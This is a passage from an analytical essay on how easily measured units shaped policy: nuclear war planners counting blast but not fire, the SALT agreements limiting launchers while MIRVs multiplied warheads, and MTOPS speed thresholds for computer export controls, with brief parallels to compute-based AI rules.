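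Fire damages a larger area than blast does, by an amount that depends on what the planner wants to knock down. The first row of the table uses Eden's figure, and the other rows give approximate distances scaled from published government data.

| Blast pressure | Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) | Burned area compared with blast area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 psi | 0.7 | 1.5 | 26–42 times |
| 10 psi, enough to wreck many large buildings | 1.5 | 7 | 6–9 times |
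| 5 psi, enough to destroy ordinary houses | 2.2 | 15 | 3–4 times |
| 5 psi, with the weapon exploding about a mile up | 2.9 | 26 | 1.5–2.5 times |

The last row matters because the physicist Peter Zimmerman objected, in a 2005 review of the book in *Physics Today*, that blast damage depends strongly on the height of the explosion. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that he had wrongly described her example as a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level. Harold Brode, a physicist whose work she relied on, defended the low burst as a reasonable way to attack such a solid building, but conceded that a higher burst might damage more of the city. Raising the burst narrows the gap between the reach of blast and the reach of fire but doesn't close it, because the reach of the fire hardly changes across a wide range of heights.

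Eden wrote that a nuclear firestorm would extend two to five times farther than blast damage. On the figures above, that is about right for sturdy buildings and too high for houses. Fire adds the most damage to targets that are strong enough to survive the blast but have flammable contents. At Hiroshima, a massive power station building withstood the blast and then burned out.

### Objections to the first war plan

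Officials knew about these fires from the start of the hydrogen bomb era. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1952 RAND study by Brodie, Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset. They expected a firestorm as far as four miles from a five-megaton explosion, and their findings reached President Truman. Yet the blast measure spread beyond the Air Force. In 1957, to show Secretary of State John Foster Dulles what an American attack would do to the Soviet Union, a State Department official imagined the megatons spread over the whole country and described the resulting blast pressure.

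That year John Morse, a naval captain advising the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that had counted the "bonus" effects of nuclear weapons and concluded that smaller weapons could do the required damage. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

The sharpest objections came in late 1960, when a new planning staff, run by the head of the Strategic Air Command, finished the first SIOP. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited the staff's headquarters and reported that it had measured damage by blast alone and neglected heat, fire and fallout. Eisenhower said Kistiakowsky's briefing "frightened the devil out of me". Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, also worried that counting only blast had inflated the number of weapons required. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that "it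 is certain that there will be many firestorms".

Burke had been fighting the Air Force's control of the plan, so he was not neutral. He also complained that the staff demanded too much blast damage. The damage at Hiroshima, where some facilities never worked again, would not have met the staff's standard. That standard was so high that a planner who counted fire would still have asked for too many weapons in 1960.

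Gates and Kistiakowsky left office in January 1961. In June the planning staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city where the bomb had not caused one. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked with Eden, argues that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, which spread up its sloping valley as if up a chimney.

Counting only blast clearly raised the number of weapons that planners asked for. Its effect on the number the country bought is harder to establish, because politics heavily influenced McNamara's figure of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States probably built far more warheads than it needed, as Eden claims, for several reasons that include counting only blast.

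### The attempt to add fire

Brode began making the case in the late 1970s at Pacific-Sierra Research, a California consulting company. In the early 1980s he persuaded the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, to fund the research.

Brode and Small's *Fire in Targeting Urban/Industrial Areas* modelled fire damage in three parts. First, the flash ignites whatever is in view of it. For a one-megaton weapon, they gave heavy curtains, bedding and upholstery an even chance of starting a destructive fire when exposed to 22 calories per square centimetre. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking electrical equipment, fuel lines and open flames. Finally, the fires spread, which the model represented crudely by doubling the share of buildings alight at each distance. Even when cloud blocked three-quarters of the heat, the model predicted complete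 fire damage five miles from the explosion, where the blast pressure was only about 3 psi.

Brode and Small then varied nine inputs together, including haze, snow, building types and precautions against fire. Moving all nine from one standard deviation below their middle values to one above doubled the distance at which half the buildings would burn. Moving them from two below to two above changed the distance by a factor of five and the area by a factor of 25. They still concluded that nuclear fires were "quantifiable and predictable". They expected the range to be narrower for a specific city and season, although they had estimated many of the inputs without much data.

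*Fire Damage and Strategic Targeting* (Brode and Small, 1983) reached a more careful conclusion about distance. With reasonable values, fire damage extended to where blast was weak, but it extended beyond comparable blast damage only with less conservative values. The report also proposed making fire calculations compatible with the VN system so that planners could keep their existing method. Brode's team worked on this for the rest of the decade, and one of its later reports assigned fire ratings in VN terms and worked through 288 examples.

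In 1992 the Pentagon decided against using the method for predicting fire damage. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled further research. He thought that fire was unpredictable and that planners didn't need to predict it. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he told Eden, because it only added to the damage.

Interest in fire damage revived a little in the late 1990s, though the details are classified. Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000. He also spoke at a workshop in 2004 and subtitled his notes on it "You Can't Get There from Here". In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) wrote that the advocates of including fire had lost and that the outcome still stood. The calculations behind current war plans are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether planners have changed them since.

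### Routine or uncertainty

Zimmerman offered the simpler explanation that nobody could reliably compute the damage from mass fires until the 1980s. This is a good defence of the 1960 plan, because a commander ordered to guarantee that a target is destroyed should not rely on fire damage his staff cannot calculate. Blast is also much easier to predict, since its reach grows regularly with the weapon's yield and testers had measured it many times. Reitter, McCallen and Kang, in *Literature Survey of Blast and Fire Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, prepared for the federal emergency agency, still listed basic gaps in the knowledge of fire. Researchers lacked a good way to work out how buildings shade each other from the flash, and needed to know more about how blast affects fires already burning.

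Eden explains why those gaps lasted so long. The planners had money, secrecy and a reason to study damage, but they spent their effort on blast while civil defence offices studied fire. This is path dependence, since each improvement in the blast method made it harder to start on another. The uncertainty was real in 1960, but the Air Force had done little to reduce it.

The 1992 decision is the better test because by then planners had a method written in their own terms. Colley's doubts about prediction fit Zimmerman's explanation. Colley's remark about gravy fits Eden's, because planners can leave extra damage unmeasured only if their job is to ensure a minimum. The Air Force's desire for weapons is a poor explanation for this decision, since Colley was a Navy officer, the arsenal was shrinking, and counting fire would have helped him cover the same targets with fewer warheads. Eden also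 looked for evidence that officers had avoided the subject out of horror or fear of public disgust, and found nothing significant.

Her argument is weakest on the physics, which she treats as settled. She admits that this was a choice, that the issue was politically far from closed, and that the physicists who convinced her could be wrong. Researchers who thought firestorms unpredictable modelled fire as spreading from building to building, so that a gap or a change of wind could stop it. Brode and Postol replied that a large weapon lights fires across the whole area at once, so how they spread matters much less. Brode and Postol have the better argument for a large weapon over a dense city on a clear day, and Hiroshima burned this way after a much smaller explosion. The doubters have a stronger case when the weapon is small, the buildings are scattered and there is fog.

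Uncertainty is a good reason to use a low estimate of fire damage when calculating how many weapons will surely destroy a factory, but not when a president asks how many people living nearby will die. Leaving fire out amounts to assuming that it kills nobody, which even the most doubtful researchers did not believe.

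## Counting launchers in the SALT agreements

American war planners counted the kind of damage they could predict best. Similarly, the negotiators who first limited Soviet and American missiles counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles, because launchers were the easiest part of a missile force to see.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. Their first round ended in May 1972 with the ABM Treaty and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither country could start building more fixed ICBM launchers. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by scrapping an equal number of old launchers. The State Department (1972) gave Congress these figures:

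| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, May 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missiles, ceiling after scrapping old launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Total, with or without the exchange | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The agreement contains no ICBM totals, and the Soviet figure was an American estimate. The agreement also excluded bombers, of which the United States had far more.

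### What a satellite could see

Each country had to use its own satellites and radars, which the agreement calls "national technical means", to check the other's compliance. Satellites could easily photograph a silo under construction or a submarine in a shipyard. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. They also agreed not to widen their silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, a change that would show in a photograph.

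Photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. Inspectors would have had to open the nose cone to count them, and the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. The Americans were also reluctant to admit inspectors. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* from July 1969 record that Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked how many weapon secrets this "screwdriver" approach would expose. John McCloy, who had negotiated on disarmament for Kennedy, recalled that the Atomic Energy Commission and members of Congress had disliked the idea when officials studied it years before. Washington had never had to decide whether to accept such inspections because the Soviets had always refused them.

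### How 1,710 launchers came to carry 7,000 warheads

President Johnson approved the American programme for MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) in 1965. Besides getting past Soviet defences, the separately aimed warheads were a cheap way to add firepower. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970. By 1978 its missile force looked roughly like this:

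| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Older ICBMs | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | about 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

With one warhead on each launcher, the same force would have had 1,710. (Many Polaris missiles carried three warheads, but all three fell on the same target, so the table counts them as one.)

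The Soviet Union began putting multiple warheads on its missiles later than the United States, but it put more of them on land-based missiles. By the mid-1980s it had about 1,398 ICBM launchers, some 220 fewer than in 1972, because it had exchanged old silos for submarine launchers. Those launchers carried about 6,420 warheads, with ten on each SS-18, the largest missile.

The totals for all strategic weapons, including those on bombers, are less certain, because published estimates differ over how many weapons each bomber would carry. Rounded, they are:

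| Strategic warheads | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000–5,000 | about 2,000 |
| 1980 | 9,000–10,000 | 6,000–7,500 |
| 1990 | 11,000–12,000 | 10,000–11,000 |

MIRVs also made a first strike look more promising. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can destroy only 500 silos with its whole force. If each carries ten, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800.

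### The attempt to ban MIRVs

Satellites and radar could detect MIRV flight tests but could not count the warheads on a deployed missile. A MIRV ban would therefore have been much easier to check if both countries had stopped testing before either trusted the weapon enough to deploy it. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American records to reconstruct how the two countries missed that chance.

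Johnson hoped to open talks in autumn 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August prevented them. Nixon's administration did not start talks until November 1969. By June 1969, the United States had made seven MIRV test flights of the Minuteman and planned 21 more over the next year. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, blames the delay for the lack of any limit on MIRVs.

Smith wanted both countries to "stop where we are" and ban MIRVs and missile defences together. At the July 1969 meeting he warned that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The State Department, McCloy's advisory committee and a group of scientists who advised Kissinger backed him. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

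The Joint Chiefs, most of the Pentagon's civilian leaders, Nixon and Kissinger opposed a ban on MIRVs. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969 show the chiefs' reason. Nixon called Smith's plan a "gimmick" and asked General Earle Wheeler, the chiefs' chairman, why MIRVs mattered, since "enough is enough". Wheeler answered that they allowed the United States to hit more targets. The extra warheads added little by McNamara's test of assured destruction, but they were very useful to war planners working from a list of military targets.

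In April 1970 each government proposed a MIRV ban that suited it. The Americans, who had nearly finished testing, proposed to ban tests and deployment but not production, with on-site inspections. The Soviets, who had not yet tested MIRVs, proposed to ban production and deployment but not tests, and refused inspections. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added the inspections so that the Soviets would reject the proposal. That is likely, since Nixon had forbidden Smith to propose a full ban and Kissinger's own scientists thought it could be checked without inspectors.

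But the problem of checking was real. The National Reconnaissance Office memorandum *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records that a government panel had failed to find a definition of a test ban that would rule out MIRV tests. Wheeler also feared that the Soviets would test MIRVs on shorter-range missiles. No one knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan. By the summer of 1970 the Americans had finished their tests, so a ban on testing would have stopped only the Soviets.

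### Did the unit of account cause the growth?

Smith's phrase suggests that the launcher ceilings pushed the two countries into building warheads. This is doubtful for the United States, which had approved MIRVs seven years before the agreement and had chosen to stop at 1,054 ICBMs because new warheads on old missiles were cheaper than new missiles. The Soviet programme was also under way. In 1969 Smith's agency forecast that the Soviets could fit eight warheads to each of their largest missiles by 1978, which was close to what they did.

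The agreement's defenders told sceptics to compare it with what would have happened without it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) argue that it interrupted the Soviet build-up and did not affect American MIRVs. Without ceilings, the Soviet Union could have gone on digging silos and later put several warheads in each. This is a good argument, though the notes also show that the negotiators were not trying to limit warheads.

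The ceilings probably still increased the pressure to build MIRVs, because a country that cannot add launchers can add missile warheads only by putting more on each missile. Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. His deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. The critics focused on what the Soviet Union could do later. One objected in 1972 testimony, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), that the agreement allowed the Soviet Union many more launchers and much more payload, the weight its missiles could carry. MIRVs would let it use that payload to carry more warheads.

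Counting launchers suited the Pentagon because it did not restrict missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). Verification can't fully explain the choice, since American officials could also have limited MIRV flight tests, which they expected to be able to detect. By 1972 launchers were the best thing left to limit, but only because the White House had passed up limits on flight tests.

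Once the launcher count was in an agreement, it shaped American politics. The White House official Marshall Wright predicted that most voters would not accept the Soviets' active building programme as the reason they had more launchers: "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". Congress soon asked that any later treaty give the United States levels no lower than the Soviet Union's. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

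By then Kissinger knew what the launcher count left out. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that equal numbers of MIRVs would not help, because "it just makes it a first strike world again". He tried to persuade Moscow to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, a position he privately called embarrassingly cynical. Brezhnev refused. The launcher count therefore met, for a few years, all three parts of the test for a hardened frame, though negotiators soon began to amend it.

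The count also left out weapons other than MIRVs. Among land-based missiles, the 1972 agreement covered only those with a range of more than about 5,500 kilometres, the distance between the north-eastern United States and the north-western Soviet Union. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, which threatened Europe and Asia. The United States developed long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and also fell outside the limits. Both countries had other reasons for building these weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, was replacing ageing missiles aimed at Europe. Still, negotiators tend to limit what they can verify, which gives governments a reason to invest in whatever is left out. Rules that count the computing operations used to train an AI model face the same difficulty.

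### Adding warheads to the count

Ford and Brezhnev also agreed at Vladivostok that no more than 1,320 of the 2,400 could have MIRVs. Their officials then had to work out how to tell which missiles had them. A November 1975 paper in the Ford Library lists MIRV verification among the unresolved issues.

The SALT II treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, settled how to count missiles with MIRVs. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. At two Soviet sites in Ukraine, silos for missiles with one warhead looked much like silos for missiles with six, and the Soviet Union agreed to count all 180 silos as MIRVed. The treaty allowed each side 1,200 MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 820 could be ICBMs. It also barred both sides from adding warheads to existing types, which limited the SS-18 to ten although it could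 have carried many more.

The limits were still generous, since 820 ICBMs with ten warheads each would have carried 8,200. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. The Senate never approved it, but both governments broadly kept to it until Reagan abandoned it in 1986.

START I, signed in July 1991, directly limited each side to 6,000 warheads. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, such as ten for the SS-18 and three for the Minuteman III, and multiplied that number by the missiles deployed. Halving the SS-18 force from 308 to 154 therefore removed 1,540 warheads from the Soviet total. Under these rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. Inspectors could now visit missile bases and check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its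 type.

The rules still undercounted bomber weapons. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen or more bombs, which lowered the official totals considerably. The usual defence was that bombers take hours to arrive and so are poor weapons for a surprise attack, which gave negotiators a reason to favour them.

In 1993 the two countries agreed in START II to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles, more than twenty years after Smith had proposed to stop them. The treaty never took effect, and Russia renounced it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

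New START, in force from February 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. Before an inspection, the host country declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile. The host opened its nose and covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, and the treaty left out warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons.

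### After February 2026

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that negotiations should already have begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

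Both countries can now put more warheads on the missiles they have. The United States cut each deployed Minuteman III to one warhead by 2014, but the missile can carry up to three, and spare warheads remain in storage. Russia's newer ICBMs carry several each. Each side can still watch the other's silos by satellite but no longer has the right to inspect the inside of a missile.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. Their statement contained no steps towards limits.

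Equal ceilings would be hard to apply to three countries. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China has usually said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first, although Xi did not repeat this at the summit. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

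## Speed limits on exported computers

Just as satellites could count missile launchers, anyone with a maker's specifications could calculate a computer's top speed. From 1991 the United States and its allies used such a calculation to decide which computers to sell to countries they distrusted.

The United States and its allies had coordinated export controls since 1949 through CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls). The controls covered fast computers because these help to design nuclear weapons, break codes and find submarines. Washington freed the first personal computers from the controls in 1985, since factories around the world were making them by the million. Supercomputers were easier to control because few firms outside the United States and Japan made them. From 1984 the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models and coordinated their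 export. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, reports that manufacturers found the unpublished terms arbitrary. In 1991 Washington and Tokyo replaced the list with a speed threshold.

### Composite theoretical performance

The number was composite theoretical performance (CTP), which CoCom had adopted in June 1990. It estimated how many operations a computer's hardware could perform per second under ideal conditions, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula gave less credit for operations on numbers with fewer bits. An operation on W-bit numbers counted as 1/3 + W/96 of an operation, so a 64-bit operation counted as one and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

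Suppose a chip runs at 800 million cycles a second and can do either two 64-bit or four 32-bit operations per cycle. Its 64-bit speed is 800 × 2 = 1,600 MTOPS, and its 32-bit speed is 800 × 4 × 2/3 = 2,133 MTOPS. The formula used the higher figure. Under a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, the chip would need a licence because of its 32-bit arithmetic. That arithmetic is good for video and games, but most scientific work on supercomputers used 64-bit numbers.

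CTP left out the size of a computer's memory, how fast data moved between its processors, and its software. These can matter more than speed. When NASA tried a standard set of test programs on ordinary workstations, slightly over half of the programs were too big to run on any of the workstations. Two computers with the same CTP could therefore differ greatly in how useful they were to a weapons designer.

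CoCom's members had accepted this because they wanted a measure that depended only on hardware, so that an official could rate any machine without running a program on it. Goodman and colleagues thought CTP did this about as well as any single number could. No benchmark at the time accurately rated even a fraction of the machines on sale across a broad range of uses.

### The limits and the market

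In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licences, and Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. The hard cases were the 50 countries in Tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. For 1991 and 1994, the table gives the speed above which strict controls applied to supercomputers. From 1996, it gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence. The later figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

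| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) | Machines widely on sale (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Desktop with an Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Multiprocessor servers in mid-1995: about 4,200 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Multiprocessor servers: about 4,800 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Machines the government thought it could not control: up to 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Fastest desktop chips that summer: 3,000–4,000 |
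| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor servers due in early 2001: 26,000 |

The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), to 190,000 a year later. That was nearly a thousand times the first limit, set in 1991, so the limit had doubled roughly once a year. Officials were willing to raise it but had trouble keeping up with advances in computing. They had been warned about this in 1991, when a subpanel contributing to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them to the progress of computing.

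### The band in which a limit makes sense

Goodman and colleagues tried to work out what the limit should be. They reasoned that a limit is worth having only if some important military problems need a very fast computer, a hostile country can use one to solve them, and governments can stop that country from getting one. The limit must therefore be higher than the power of machines that anyone can buy and lower than the power those military problems need.

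They set the bottom of this band by asking what makes a computer hard to track. Small, cheap machines sold in large numbers through dealers are hard to track, as are machines that owners can upgrade. The fastest machines of this kind in mid-1995 were multiprocessor servers such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A buyer could get a small version, below the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards without telling the manufacturer. The team assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale.

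To find the upper limit, they asked engineers and military users for the smallest machine on which each job could usefully run. Many weapons-development jobs needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, a level of computing that export controls could no longer restrict. The controls also could not restrict the computing needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode, though nuclear weapons had been a main reason for them. One group of more demanding uses, including sonar development and radar imaging, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

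| Year | Fastest machine beyond control (MTOPS) | Next group of military uses (MTOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 1.7 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 1.5 |
| 1997 (forecast) | 7,600 | 10,000 | 1.3 |

At the growth rate forecast from 1996 to 1997, the last gap would close in about seven months. The team expected machines that could not be controlled to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. It also expected new military uses that would need even faster computers, so the band might reopen at higher speeds. But it judged that the controls would weaken significantly and recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

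The administration's limit for civilian buyers, 7,000, was at the top of the band. Its limit for military buyers in the same countries was 2,000, far below the bottom. The team had warned that controls set below the band would be ineffective and would damage the credibility of the whole system. A separate limit made some sense as a way of refusing to help a foreign army, but exporters had to know who the real buyer was, which could be difficult in China.

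The bottom of the band was also disputed. GAO's 1998 review *Export Controls* concluded that the Stanford team had not shown that machines of this speed were uncontrollable. This is a fair criticism of a three-month study that relied heavily on judgement. But the study's forecasts held up fairly well, since by 2000 the government expected four-processor computers of about 24,000 MTOPS.

### A number in the statute book

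Congress suspected that the administration's export controls were too loose, after reports that Russia and China had evaded them to get American supercomputers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), President Clinton signed the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998 on 18 November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats.

The act wrote 2,000 MTOPS into law. Anyone exporting a faster computer to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, and any of five agencies could require a licence by objecting within ten days. Commerce also had to check on every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the figure only by sending Congress a report on foreign availability, all potential military uses and the effect on national security, and then waiting 180 days.

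In July 1999 the administration decided that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control. It raised the limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 almost immediately. The advance-notice threshold and the limit for military buyers, which was tied to it, stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000.

Desktop computers passed the 2,000 threshold during the wait. Apple's Power Mac G4 went on sale in the autumn of 1999 and was fast enough to fall under the rules. Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The advertisement exaggerated the controls. An exporter could still sell a G4 to a school in Beijing after giving ten days' notice, and needed a licence only if an agency objected or the buyer was military. But the Commerce Department now had to process paperwork for home computers because of a figure the government had already judged unenforceable.

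Congress made the president wait because it reasonably wanted an explanation before controls were loosened, but it didn't get much of one. GAO found that the president's August 2000 report dealt with 22 military uses, although the Pentagon already had a study listing 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

One regulation exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review procedure. In 1998 the general limit for national security controls rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered any computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that officials had raised the other limits several times but repeatedly overlooked this one.

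### Clusters

CTP was designed for single machines, each with one owner and one location. By the late 1990s a competent university department could build its own supercomputer by connecting ordinary computers with an ordinary network and using free software to divide a problem among them. Each computer was below the limit, and the formula could not rate the network as a whole.

The combined speed of eight desktop computers of 3,500 MTOPS each matched the limit of August 2000. Adding up their speeds overstates a cluster's performance, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. But even if two-thirds of the speed were lost, 24 desktops would reach the limit. GAO's report describes clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, and includes a photograph of one at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. An analysis from the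 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, put the cost of connecting the machines at 10 to 30 per cent of their price. It warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

GAO concluded in December 2000 that the control system was "ineffective" and that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. The Commerce and Defense departments generally agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS but rejected its proposal for a panel of experts.

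The verdict is strongest for problems that divide neatly into parts, such as searching for a code key. Clusters did badly at tasks in which every processor constantly needs results from the others. They also needed too much space and power for an aircraft or a submarine, and they were harder to run than to build. Controls on a few specialised machines could therefore still deny a foreign military some capabilities. Researchers everywhere built clusters because they were cheap, and nobody had built them mainly to get around export rules.

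By then, the reports to Congress had stopped using half of the 1995 test. Officials set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS, slightly above the 26,000 of the next mass-market servers, which kept it above what anyone could buy. They did not show that it was below what any important military use needed. Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each speed. GAO counted 47 military uses that ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one. Keeping the old limit would not have kept those machines out of reach, but officials had no measure of what they were losing.

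GAO listed a dozen alternatives. Licensing officials could count processors, but engineers disagreed on what a processor was. Officials could use a standard benchmark, but designers could build machines to do badly on it. Indexing the limit to sales or to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers would have ended the lag but would not have dealt with clusters. Controls on networking equipment came too late because factories all over the world were making it.

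### What the controls delayed

Defenders of the system can point to its record before computer clusters. Goodman and colleagues found few Cold War cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. The Elbrus-2, the fastest computer the Soviet Union put into series production in the 1980s, could do 94 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimal points) a second. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million. The Soviet chip industry was weak for other reasons, but buying Western machines would have been an easy way around that weakness.

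Controls could also be useful without stopping every shipment. A country that smuggled in a supercomputer paid more, waited longer and got no help from the manufacturer when it broke down. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of September 1998 found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. This is evidence that the limits still had some effect in the late 1990s, at least on buyers who wanted a complete machine.

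Because the limit was simple, exporters could tell in advance whether they needed permission, and officials could concentrate on the few sales that mattered. After the limits rose in 1996, the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

The controls encouraged India to develop the skills that would later make them easy to evade. India bought a Cray in 1986 for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept its other scientists from using it. Partly because of such conditions, and partly because of the cost, Indian engineers started building their own machines from many ordinary chips working in parallel. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 Param systems, some of them abroad, including in Russia.

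No one seems to have measured how long the limits delayed foreign weapons programmes, so the case for them rests on a few comparisons and common sense. That case is strong enough to make the Cold War controls look worthwhile, but it is much weaker for the late 1990s, when most of the identified military applications could run on uncontrolled computers.

### Adjusted peak performance

After GAO's report, an advisory committee of government and industry experts looked for a better formula. In December 2005 the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had succeeded CoCom, agreed on adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. APP counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. It multiplies that rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The result is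 in weighted teraflops (WT).

The new limit was 0.75 WT. Vector machines had a weight of 0.9 and other machines 0.3, so a vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary parallel machine at 2.5 trillion. The weights reflect a judgement that vector machines were more valuable for military work and harder to replace with off-the-shelf parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the weight of 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how non-vector machines performed compared with vector ones.

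APP corrected the formula's bias towards short numbers, which the Bureau estimated had overstated the scientific power of ordinary chips by up to a factor of two. But it was still a speed limit on machines and could not stop anyone from connecting small ones. Officials dealt with clusters by setting the limit high enough to allow for the Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. This was more honest than the reports of 2000, and it left controls mainly on the specialised machines that could still be controlled.

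MTOPS had remained in use for about a decade after Goodman and colleagues set out its defects, and more than five years after GAO called it invalid. By the test used for the other cases, the unit had become locked in, although the limits expressed in it had not. The United States continued to restrict exports by computing speed after it dropped MTOPS, and since 2022 it has also used operations per second to restrict exports of AI chips.

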